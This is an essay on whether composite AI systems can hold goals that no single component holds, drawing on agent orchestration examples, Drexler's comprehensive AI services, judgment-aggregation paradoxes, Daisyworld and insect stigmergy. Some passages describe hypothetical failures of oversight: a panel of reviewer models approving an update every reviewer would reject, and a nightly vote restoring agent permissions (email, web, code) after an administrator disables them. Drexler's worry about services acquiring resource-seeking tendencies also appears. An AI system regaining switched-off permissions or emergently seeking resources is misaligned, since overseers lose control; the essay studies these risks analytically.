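# Goals held by a composite AI system that no single component represents

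## What would it mean for an AI system to have a goal that none of its parts has?

A composite AI system consists of several components, such as language models, software tools and file stores, connected so that the output of some becomes the input of others. Engineers can test each component alone, but people also describe the behaviour of the whole system, much as they describe that of a firm or a government, as an attempt to bring something about. Usually they can find this aim stated in the user's request, a model's instructions or a file. The harder case is a system that steers towards an outcome that no component or file specifies and that results only from how the parts connect. Whether such systems exist, and how anyone would know, depends on what one means by a goal and where in a system one looks for it.

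### The parts of a composite system

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for running teams of the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a lead model receives an engineering job. It assigns code review to a second model and test writing to a third, reads their results and chooses the next step. The lead is the orchestrator, the component that splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. All three models share a file system and access credentials, but each keeps its own conversation history, so the reviewer has only the information the lead sends it and what it finds in the files. The orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. In that case, the lead writes code that runs many agents (models that act step by step, using tools) and passes results from one to the next while the lead does something else, so the code determines what each agent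 sees.

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a larger system working on a single task. In one sentence, the user asked for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing the characters, behaviours for those characters and a mode for playing the result.

A planner model turned this sentence into a specification with 16 features, to be built over ten rounds. The planner had been instructed to be ambitious, and it included several features the user had not mentioned, such as sound effects and shareable links to finished games. Before each round, a second model, the generator, proposed what it would build and how to check it. A third model, the evaluator, reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The agreement for the third round had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The generator then wrote the code. The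 evaluator opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and marked the work on several measures, including functionality and visual design. If any mark fell below its minimum, the evaluator sent the work back to the generator with a list of faults.

This cost over twenty times as much as giving the same sentence to one model alone, but it produced a game the engineer could play. In the single model's version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls.

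Some qualities of the finished product are easier to trace to a single component than others. Without the planner, the generator built something with fewer features, so the wider scope evidently came from the planner. But when the engineer cut the system back radically to make it cheaper, performance fell and it was no longer clear which components it had depended on. The engineer then removed one component at a time and checked how each removal changed the result. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide to five ways of connecting agents, describes an arrangement in which agents have no coordinator and read from and write to a common store. The system's behaviour comes from interactions between the agents rather than from a design imposed from above. This makes it less predictable, and should make its qualities even harder to trace to one component.

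### Behaving as if there were a goal, and containing one

The usual behavioural sign of a goal is persistence. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo's pursuit of Juliet. If a card blocks the filings, they stay pressed against it, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. Romeo's end is fixed and he changes his path as often as necessary, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may not get them to the magnet.

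Here, a system is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome from different starting points and after disturbances. To test this, one can block a route to the outcome and see whether the system finds another. Researchers have built formal tests around this idea, but even the informal test needs care, as a real system shows.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how he set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler had to be good enough to compile the core of the Linux operating system. There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared repository, and chose a different task if that one was already taken. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent had to continue the work from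 notes in the repository. The project went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, which looks much like persistence.

When the agents reached Linux itself, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. The agents did not find a way around this, but Carlini solved it with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with an established compiler and only a random remainder with the agents' own, so that different agents had different bugs to fix. Whether the system passes James's test therefore depends on which obstacle it faces and on whether Carlini counts as part of the system.

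Persistent behaviour towards an outcome does not show what, if anything, inside the system stands for that outcome. A system or component represents a goal when it contains a state that both stands for the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. A file that names the outcome does not represent the goal in this sense if no component ever opens it, because the file then guides no behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests separately whether an agent behaves as if it has a goal and whether it represents that goal internally. The researchers had a language model find its way to a goal square on a grid, and compared its moves with the best possible ones while varying the grid's size and the density of obstacles. Its performance depended on how hard the grid was, but held up when they changed the layout without changing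 the difficulty. They then used probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a larger model's internal activity. The probes revealed a coarse map that roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This agent both behaved as if it had a goal and contained a representation of one, but its behaviour did not guarantee that the representation existed, which is why the researchers argue that behavioural tests are not enough.

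### Dennett's chess program

The best-known example of a system with a goal that none of its parts represents is a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things at many levels, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

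In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) asked what would have to be happening inside a chess program for it to be right to say that the program has the goal of getting its queen out early. Reading the code does not settle this. The program might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, it should set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. No line of code mentions getting the queen out early, but if those circumstances regularly arise in the opening, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will construct exactly that goal. The goal is then represented, but one has to look at the running system to see it. Similarly, in the middle of a task, a language model can write itself a goal that appears in nobody's prompt, so reading the prompts does not settle the question either.

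Cummins thought this version boring and went on to others in which the program never constructs the goal. Suppose it considers its pieces from lowest-rated to highest, turning to a higher piece only when it finds no acceptable move with the lower ones, and its scoring routine rewards aggressive moves because the programmer was thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the lesser pieces' moves and reaches the queen early. The order of consideration and the scoring routine are each more or less sensible on their own, and neither is about bringing out the queen early.

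In another version, part of the explanation lies outside the program. The program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins compares this to driving directions. A list of left and right turns will take you to a particular house, but you can't work out which house from the list alone, because the destination also depends on the streets. You have to follow the list, either through real streets or on a map.

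In an intermediate case, the program does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early in the game. Cummins denies that even this program believes anything about when to deploy queens. It executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and cannot reason about the instruction or revise it in light of evidence. That seems right as philosophy of mind, but the distinction matters less to someone inspecting the system, because anyone who read that part of the program would find the instruction.

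The example shows that a description in terms of goals can be accurate and useful when nothing in the machine represents the goal. It does not show much persistence. If a few aggressive pawn moves are available in the opening, the second of these programs will presumably play them and leave its queen where it is. Nothing in it works to clear a path for the queen. By James's standard, it is closer to the filings than to Romeo. A composite system with a goal that none of its parts has would, like Dennett's program, contain no representation of the goal, but it would also have to keep reaching the outcome when something got in the way.

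### Four places where a goal may lie

A composite system offers more places to look than a chess program does. Its goal may lie in any of four.

- It may lie in one component. In a sales-writing system that Nowicki (2026), in *Multiagent*, built as a demonstration, the coordinating model has instructions to produce a sales proposal, while the instructions of the three specialists under it mention only research, case studies and prices.
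- It may be copied into many components. Carlini's agents all started from the same prompt file, so each of them had the compiler as its goal.
- It may be recorded in a shared medium, meaning a place that several components read and change. The 16 features of the game maker stood in a specification, and the generator picked its next piece of work from there.
- It may be distributed over the arrangement of the parts. Imagine a writing model that adds material whenever one reviewer complains of gaps and cuts material whenever another complains of tedium, so that its reports settle at about twelve pages from any first draft, although no prompt or file mentions a length.

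The last example is invented, but it meets both conditions. If someone deletes half of the report, the system lengthens it again, and if someone pastes in thirty pages of padding, the system removes them. No component contains the number twelve or anything that represents it, and a stricter first reviewer would change that number without anyone choosing a new one.

One can tell the four apart by asking what would have to change to produce a different outcome. For the sales proposal, it is the coordinator's instructions. For the compiler, it is every agent's copy of the prompt, since changing one copy would leave the other fifteen agents working as before. For the game maker, it is the specification. For the twelve-page report, one would have to adjust a reviewer or connect the models differently, and it would be hard to say in advance how large the adjustment should be.

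Real systems mix these arrangements. A model that reads a recorded goal has a copy of it in its working context, and Carlini's agents had both a shared prompt and running lists of remaining tasks in the repository. A goal is not distributed just because many components work toward it. Sixteen agents built the compiler, and each could have stated what they were building.

The fourth category, distributed goals, is also the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out the other three. Goals in those categories can be found in a component or a record. A distributed goal is in neither, and failing to find a goal is weak evidence that it is absent when the components are language models, whose internal states people can read only in part.

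### Drexler's services

In AI, the question grew out of K. Eric Drexler's proposal for thinking about very capable AI without assuming a single artificial mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of the subject had typically pictured a rational agent pursuing some overall aim, while AI in actual use looked more like a collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and search. He called the extension of this picture Comprehensive AI Services, a range of services that expands to cover practically any task, including developing new services. Drexler argued that if AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research, and AI technology can then improve AI technology without any one system rewriting itself. Each service can stay bounded however much it knows. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge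 of history, psychology and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Complex work can be done by combining specialised services, some of which coordinate the rest.

The worry is that bounded services might together behave as an agent. Drexler answered in part that they need not, because a system of rational agents does not have to maximise any single utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and many agents together differ in structure from one agent. But Drexler expected something like goals to appear in such systems without anyone intending them. Some aims, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any further purpose, and Drexler held that these would arise as "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, rather than as an agent's will. Drexler based a safety argument on this picture but listed the conditions for avoiding emergent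 agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

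## How can a system pursue an end that no part of it aims at?

Two mechanisms from outside AI, voting and feedback, show step by step how unintended tendencies of the kind Drexler expected can arise. Legal scholars and philosophers have analysed voting in detail. The best-known example of feedback producing such tendencies is an imaginary planet where only daisies grow.

### Three reviewers and a vote

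Suppose an AI agent proposes to install an update on a company's servers. The system installs it only if the update comes from a trusted source, it has passed its tests, and the company can undo it later. Three reviewer models vote on each condition, and ordinary code counts the votes.

| | Trusted source? | Tests passed? | Reversible? | Would install? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | no | no |
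| Reviewer B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reviewer C | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

Each condition wins by two votes to one, so the code installs the update, although every reviewer would have refused.

No reviewer reasoned badly, and the code counted the votes correctly. But a different pair of reviewers accepted each condition, and no reviewer accepted all three. Majority voting on each condition can turn a unanimous refusal into an approval only if there are at least three conditions. With two, the majorities share at least one reviewer, who accepts both conditions and would therefore approve.

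*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in an employee-owned company, where the workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each worker will vote to give up the rise only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each of these three claims, but every worker rejects at least one, so nobody wants to give up the rise.

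The puzzle began in law, where scholars called it the doctrinal paradox. In a breach-of-contract case, one judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. Two of the three accept each condition for liability, but two would also find the defendant not liable. In the general version, called the discursive dilemma, a group sometimes can't follow both its members' votes on the reasons and their votes on the conclusion.

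Developers already build panels of roughly this kind. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading the work of AI agents in which five models vote on each criterion. Code then adds up the weights of the criteria that won a majority, and the work passes if the total reaches a threshold. With the threshold set at the full score, this is the update example with two more reviewers. Three criteria are again enough to produce the paradox, since each can pass by three votes to two while the six dissenting votes include at least one from every model. Panels of small models split three to two on about 30% of criteria, and panels of large models on about 9%. Narrow votes don't always produce the paradox, because the same two models may dissent every time, but panels of small models evidently give it more chances to occur.

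### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope to escape by finding a cleverer rule than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that a very wide class of rules fails. They consider a group of two or more people who judge several connected propositions, including at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from them). A rule turns these personal judgments into judgments of the group. List and Pettit ask three things of it:

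- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of such personal judgments.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule meeting all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

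To prove this for three people, suppose that one accepts both P and Q, another only P, and the third only Q. Then P, Q, and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together require the rule to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires the group to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the group has rejected P. The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well.

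A designer therefore has to give something up. An orchestrator with the final say breaks anonymity. The update system breaks systematicity, because its reviewers vote only on the conditions, and code derives the decision from those votes. A designer can also require larger majorities and leave some questions undecided. With four propositions (the three conditions and the decision), accepted judgments stay consistent if each needs more than three quarters of the votes, which means a unanimous vote on a panel of three. Under that rule, no condition would have passed, and the update would not have been installed on the servers.

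The remaining practical escape is a kind of agreement in which the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the judgments of the member in the middle. A panel of nearly identical models would probably meet this condition much of the time, but there would be little use in combining them.

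So a composite system that settles every question consistently will sometimes have to overrule most of its members on something, unless their views align. List still works on this problem. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) reports on his newer work with the economist Franz Dietrich and notes that the problem matters for AI systems in which several agents pool information.

### From a verdict to a goal

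Installing one update is not yet pursuing a goal. If an administrator removed the update, nothing in the voting procedure would reinstall it, so a single verdict is no evidence of the persistence that James looked for.

A group that makes repeated decisions can begin to have a policy. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must vote on spending elsewhere, and its earlier decisions are relevant to that vote. If the party keeps its later votes consistent with its earlier ones, outsiders can use the resulting policy to predict what it will do. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on the theory of judgment aggregation, holds that a group needs some structure for forming joint judgments before it counts even as a "proto-agent". A central bank's monetary policy committee may qualify, but a random crowd of pedestrians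 does not.

A party can have a consistent policy and still do nothing when events undo its work. A group can persist in pursuing an end only if its voters learn the results of their decisions. Suppose that three reviewers vote every night on whether an agent may read email, browse the web and run code. Reviewer A would allow email and web, B web and code, and C email and code. They vote on each permission separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so the agent gets all three, a combination that every reviewer considers too dangerous.

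If an administrator switches off web access in the morning, A and B restore it that night. From any of the eight possible settings, a single round of votes leaves every permission on. No reviewer wants that setting, since each would switch something off, and no prompt or file lists it as a target. This is a distributed goal, but a modest one. The system has only one route to the outcome, so if someone jams a switch, it will keep voting every night without reaching it. The parts of the outcome are also easy to find, since each permission has two reviewers who want it on, but no reviewer aims for the combination, which they all considered dangerous.

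Training could supply the repetition less artificially. Looram and colleagues intend their grades to be used both for testing models and as rewards for training them. If a panel passes work that each of its members would have failed, and a developer trains a model on the panel's verdicts, every round of training pushes the model towards more such work. The trained model might then acquire the tendency itself, in which case the tendency would no longer be distributed across the panel.

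### Daisyworld

Each reviewer in the permissions example aims at part of the outcome, but feedback can also work in a system whose parts aim at nothing. The scientist James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis proposed that life on Earth helps to keep the planet habitable. Critics, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, objected that organisms would need foresight or planning to do this. Lovelock answered with a model called Daisyworld. *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) sets out its equations.

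Black and white daisies grow on a planet of bare grey ground. Let W and B be the shares of the planet that white and black daisies cover, and x the share that remains bare. Albedo is the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects. Watson and Lovelock give white daisies an albedo of 0.75, black daisies 0.25 and bare ground 0.5, so the albedo of the whole planet is

A = 0.75W + 0.25B + 0.5x

The planet's temperature P, in degrees Celsius, is the one at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

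σ(P + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, S a standard amount of sunlight, and L the brightness of the sun, with 1 as the normal value. Dark patches are warmer than the planet as a whole and pale patches cooler. A patch with albedo a has the temperature

T = P + 20(A − a)

in which the number 20 stands for how poorly heat spreads from one patch to another. The temperature of a patch then sets the growth rate of the daisies on it:

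g = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Growth peaks at 22.5 °C, the preferred temperature of both colours, and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. Daisies spread only onto bare ground, and they die at a constant rate of 0.3, so white cover changes at the rate

dW/dt = W(xg − 0.3)

and black cover follows the same equation with its own growth rate.

We can work out the steady state by hand. For both covers to hold steady, xg must equal 0.3 for each colour, so the two growth rates must be equal. Black patches are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones, because the albedos differ by 0.5 and 20 × 0.5 = 10. Their growth rates are therefore equal only when their temperatures are equally far from the peak, with black patches at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C.

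Now let the sun suddenly become 10% brighter. The equations give these values:

| | Before | Just after | Once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's temperature | 21.8 °C | 29.0 °C | 20.9 °C |
| Black patches | 27.5 °C | 34.6 °C | 27.5 °C |
| White patches | 17.5 °C | 24.6 °C | 17.5 °C |
| Growth rate, black | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Growth rate, white | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Black cover | 27% | 27% | 18% |
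| White cover | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Same planet without life | 26.9 °C | 34.1 °C | 34.1 °C |

At first everything warms by about 7 degrees. The black patches are now so hot that new growth no longer replaces the daisies that die, and black cover begins to shrink by 13% per unit of time. The white patches warm from 17.5 °C to 24.6 °C, which is closer to the peak for growth. White cover begins to grow by about 2% per unit of time, then faster as dying black daisies free the ground. With more white and less black, the planet reflects more sunlight and cools. This continues until the black patches are back at 27.5 °C and the white patches at 17.5 °C, where new growth again matches deaths for each colour.

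The planet ends up cooler under the brighter sun than it was before, because each patch has returned to its old temperature but the white patches, which are cooler, now cover more of the planet.

Daisyworld has no equivalent of a thermostat's setting. Watson and Lovelock point out that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". Every daisy's growth curve peaks at 22.5 °C, but this isn't a copied goal, because the curve only describes how well a daisy grows at a given temperature, and nothing in a daisy works to bring 22.5 °C about. Watson and Lovelock also tried a version in which white clouds form over the black daisies, so that these cool the planet too. The white daisies died out, and the black ones still regulated the temperature, but on the cold side of the peak. The growth curves were the same in both versions, so they can't by themselves determine where the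 planet's temperature settles.

*Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), a review of 25 years of work on the model, reports a proof that there is exactly one steady mix of the two colours of daisy and that the planet returns to it after disturbances. This holds while the sun's brightness is between about 0.75 and 1.38 times normal. Towards the edges of that range one colour disappears, and with enough further change the other does too.

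The review compares the mechanism to a pair of reins. A rein can pull but not push, so steering takes two. In one simulation it describes, two cable cars with solar panels on their roofs are identical except that one can only wind itself to the left and the other only to the right. When a spring joins them, they follow a moving light. The two reviewers in the invented twelve-page writing system pulled against each other in the same way.

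*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also describes this process at the level of the planet, as the selection of an albedo, but concedes that doing so adds little here because the planet's albedo is just the sum of its daisies. This leaves open whether a goal at that level is real or only a convenient description.

### Objections to the model

Dawkins argued that some daisies would cheat. A daisy that made no pigment would save energy, grow faster, and still benefit from the climate the others maintained. Lovelock added grey daisies with this advantage, and the regulation hardly changed. Grey daisies thrive when the temperature is ideal and decline when it isn't, which is when regulation depends on the other colours. Wood and colleagues point out that the objection also treats colour as a sacrifice, when in this model a daisy's colour benefits the daisy itself.

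Evolution of the preferred temperature is a bigger problem. In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let daisies adapt to the temperature around them, and even slow adaptation weakened the regulation. Lenton and Lovelock replied that this version allowed life to thrive near absolute zero, and that a realistic limit on adaptation brings regulation back. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that mutation and natural selection can even widen the range over which the planet regulates itself. That seems a fair reply, but it doesn't settle the matter. In a later model, both colour and preferred temperature evolved within limits. Life survived, but the climate swung back and forth over hundreds of generations as cheats spread, caused a collapse and died back.

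An early claim that Daisyworld is chaotic is less well supported. It depended on quadrupling the birth rate and making the whole planet's temperature jump once per generation, and even then the average temperature stayed habitable.

The strongest objection is that the Daisyworld model ties what is good for a daisy to what is good for the planet. Black daisies do well in the cold and also warm the planet, while white daisies do well in the heat and also cool it. In nature, organisms often change the global environment as a by-product of something unrelated. Marine algae make a sulphur compound that probably protects them against salt stress, and its effect on the global sulphur cycle is incidental. When one researcher made colour irrelevant to a daisy's success, regulation disappeared. Regulation also fails if daisies can't keep their own patches warmer or cooler than the rest of the planet.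 Wood and colleagues accept that the original model is therefore a special case, and not a particularly common one.

Daisyworld's dependence on special conditions weakens it as evidence about the Earth. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) defends the Gaia hypothesis on different grounds, arguing that catastrophes end one network of species after another and that the stable periods between them grow longer. Daisyworld still shows that regulation needs no regulator, because one working case is enough to show that. But the special conditions suggest that feedback among AI components won't usually produce anything so orderly, and that one should ask in each case whether a component's effect on the shared environment also changes how much that component gets to do next.

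### Changing the arrangement, changing a part

The vote's outcome comes from the reviewers' opinions about sources, tests and reversibility, combined by a counting rule. Daisyworld's regulation comes from the daisies' colours and growth curve, together with sunlight, heat flow and competition for bare ground. Either outcome can disappear even if every part stays the same. If the reviewers vote on whether to install the update, instead of on the conditions, they reject it three to none. If heat spreads perfectly, so that the 20 in the temperature equation becomes 0, black and white daisies no longer regulate the temperature together.

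Something similar happens with real models. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies panels of three language models that judge whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or conflicts. In almost half of the cases where a panel gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, two judges had outvoted one that answered correctly. When any single judge could block a one-sided verdict, the panel caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67%, compared with 78% for the baseline method.

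The two mechanisms differ more when someone replaces a part. In the update example, each condition passes by a single vote, so changing any "yes" to "no" would make that condition fail. Anyone with the voting record could predict that replacing reviewer A with a second copy of B would make the trusted-source condition fail by two votes to one and keep the update off the servers.

One usually has to run Daisyworld to find out how a change to its parts will affect the whole planet. Adding grey daisies changed little, and putting clouds over the black daisies killed the white ones and left a colder but stable planet. Ralph Keeling tried a plant with the same colour as the black daisies and a growth curve of the same shape, except that it peaked at 33 °C instead of 22.5 °C. He called it kudzu, after the invasive vine. In a greenhouse it would have looked like a black daisy that grows best in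 warm weather, but in the model it outcompeted the black daisies on warm dark ground and drove them out. With no black daisies to hold it back, it heated the planet until the white daisies died, and eventually everything else did too.

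## How do insects coordinate through traces, with no plan held by any of them?

The daisies of Daisyworld affect one another through the planet's temperature. Many insects also affect one another through their surroundings, but by leaving lasting marks, such as scent trails and half-built walls. An insect can respond to a mark long after the insect that made it has left, so a colony can build a nest or settle on a route with no insect in charge. Biologists have tested this on real colonies, so insects are a better case than an imaginary planet for asking whether distributed goals exist.

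### Grassé's termites

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild their nests. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) quotes his definition, "Stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved", which means that the work already done prompts the next piece of work.

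Grassé was trying to settle an old dispute, which *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) recounts. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler had argued in 1911 that an ant colony is itself an organism, but he could not explain how its members came to act as one, and he called this higher level "at present inexplicable". The biologist Etienne Rabaud took the opposite view, that each wasp on a nest builds exactly as it would alone and the shared nest is only the sum of their separate efforts. Both had a point, because the colony's work looks coordinated, yet each insect seems to ignore the others. Grassé proposed that the insects interact indirectly, through what they build.

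His main example was pillar building. Termites carry pellets of soil and at first drop them more or less at random. On the classic account, each pellet contains a pheromone, a chemical that other termites respond to, so a larger heap attracts more pellets and grows larger still. Once a heap reaches a critical size, termites build it into a pillar. If there are too few termites, the pheromone fades before the next one arrives and no pillar forms, even though each termite follows the same rule.

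### The amount of a trace and its kind

On this account, more pheromone makes a termite more likely to drop its pellet but does not change the kind of action it takes. Theraulaz and Bonabeau call this quantitative stigmergy. In qualitative stigmergy, different kinds of trace prompt different actions.

The clearest example of responding to kinds of trace comes from the solitary mud wasp *Paralastor*. It builds a curved funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the finished shape of each stage is the cue to begin the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the wasp had finished the third stage. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance, which is the cue for the first stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a complete second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A builder comparing its work with a plan would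 presumably have patched the hole.

Because the cue is in the mud, it shouldn't matter which wasp put it there. If a wasp can't tell its own work from another's, two wasps can build one nest without any other ability to cooperate.

Paper wasps of the genus *Polistes* work together to build a comb, a sheet of six-sided cells. A wasp can start a new cell against one, two or three existing walls. Wasps are about ten times as likely to build at a three-wall site as at a two-wall site (0.55 against 0.057 in the figures that Theraulaz and Bonabeau use), so they tend to finish one row before starting another. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that wander at random and respond only to the walls around them. When the simulated wasps built at every two-wall or three-wall site they found, the comb grew uneven lobes. When they built with the probabilities measured in real colonies, the comb came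 out round, like a natural one, although neither rule specifies a round shape.

### The double bridge

The best-known experiments on quantitative stigmergy use Argentine ants, which lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest to food with a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. At first the ants used both branches about equally. Then, by chance, a few more ants took one branch and left slightly more pheromone there. This drew more ants, and soon nearly the whole colony was using that branch.

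Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, made one branch longer. Their bridge had two identical sections, each with a long and a short branch. The branches left each fork at the same angle, so that neither was easier to enter, and the short branch was on opposite sides in the two sections, in case something in the room attracted the ants to one side. Manoj and Prasath (2026), in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, list the results:

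| Length of long branch, relative to short | Short branch opened | Trials in which ants chose the short branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | at the start | 12 of 26 (for one of the two equal branches) |
| 1.4 | at the start | 15 of 18 |
| 2 | at the start | 14 of 14 |
| 2 | 30 minutes late | 2 of 18 |

To explain these results, Goss and colleagues used a rule for the choice at a fork. If A ants have already marked one branch and B ants the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first is

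P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The number k sets how many crossings it takes before the marks matter much, and n sets how sharply ants favour the more heavily marked branch. Goss and colleagues set k at 20 and n at 2. With these values, the first ant to cross raises the next ant's chance of taking the same branch from 50% to only 52%. After 30 crossings of A and 10 of B, the next ant's chance of taking A is 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or about 74%.

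We can follow this lead on its average course, ignoring chance, by letting each branch gain crossings in proportion to its current probability:

| Crossings of A | Crossings of B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 74% |
| 80 | 23 | 84% |
| 130 | 30 | 90% |
| 280 | 40 | 96% |

With n = 2, the difference 1/(k + B) − 1/(k + A) stays constant along this course. Here it is 1/75, so B never gets past 55 crossings, however many ants come. If the exponent n were 1, the chance of taking A at 30 crossings against 10 would be 62.5% and would stay there on average, so both branches would remain in use.

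It is less clear that the exponent describes anything in an individual ant. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants in an empty arena, estimated the pheromone at every point and measured how the ants turned. An ant turned in proportion to the difference in pheromone between its two sides, divided by the total on both sides. This seems to conflict with the squared rule. Perhaps an ant makes many small turns on its way through a fork, and these add up to a sharper choice. If so, even the choice rule only summarizes what happens at a fork and is not represented in any ant.

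The loop also depends on which ants leave marks. Argentine ants mark the trail both on the way out and on the way back. In Manoj and Prasath's model, if only returning ants lay pheromone and only outgoing ants follow it, two equal branches keep equal traffic at any colony size. In that case, outgoing ants never add to the marks they follow, so a lead on one branch doesn't reinforce itself.

### Why the short branch usually wins, and why it can lose

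Goss and colleagues explained the colony's preference for the short branch by timing, which doesn't require any ant to compare the branches. In their model, an ant takes 20 seconds to cross the short branch and 40 seconds to cross one twice as long. Suppose one ant a second leaves the nest and half take each branch. After 40 seconds, about ten ants have come off the short branch and marked its far end, while the first ants on the long branch are just arriving. The choice rule gives an ant that starts for home at that moment a 30² / (30² + 20²), or 69%, chance of taking the short branch. The feedback then enlarges this lead as it would any other.

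Manoj and Prasath explain the same preference without relying on timing. They treat each ant as minimising a cost, and find that the colony's traffic behaves like electric current, with longer trails offering more resistance. Both accounts predict that the colony will prefer the short branch when both branches are open from the start, so that result doesn't favour either account.

Timing explains the last row of the first table. When the short branch opened half an hour late, the long one already had a trail. Goss and colleagues counted between 317 and 1,043 ants in ten minutes, so 900 crossings in half an hour is a conservative guess. With 900 marks on the long branch and none on the short, about one ant in 2,000 takes the short branch under the choice rule. The same feedback that can lead a colony to the short branch therefore keeps this one on the long branch.

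How long a colony would stay trapped is less clear. Goss and colleagues' model leaves out evaporation because the pheromone lasts about half an hour, so the trap in the model is permanent. But they measured traffic only 20 to 30 minutes after opening the short branch, when much of the old trail would still have been there. Manoj and Prasath include evaporation and find that colonies commit to the longer route only for a time. At the settings for which they give figures, though, rival stable patterns exist only when the branches differ in length by less than about a tenth, whereas the real ants got stuck on a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other.

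### Doubts about the cement pheromone

Later work has cast more doubt on the account of termites than on that of ants. The "cement pheromone" that termites supposedly add to their pellets has proved difficult to find. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, tested whether termites can build without it. They put groups of 50 workers and 5 soldiers on discs of damp clay, with loose pellets that they had heated to 100 °C for an hour to destroy any chemical marks. They had made two small pillars on some discs and a short wall on others.

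The termites picked up pellets from all over the clay disc but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the edge of the disc. A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most sharply curved part. The wall separated height from curvature, because its top was the same height all along but curved most at the two ends, and in 7 of 11 trials the termites concentrated their building at the ends. Curvature alone didn't explain the building at the edge of the disc, which was almost flat. But water evaporated fastest at the pillar tips, the wall ends and the edge of the disc. To make this visible, Facchini and colleagues wet the same set-up with salt water and left out the termites, and salt built up where the termites had built.

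This is good evidence that termites can choose where to start building without cement pheromone. It is weaker evidence about whole nests, because the experiments covered only the first stage of building, by small groups of one species on clay that stayed damp throughout. Facchini and colleagues don't rule out other roles for pheromones, such as gathering termites in one place. They also disagree with an earlier study that found termites most active in hollows. They suspect that activity was digging, which the study did not separate from building.

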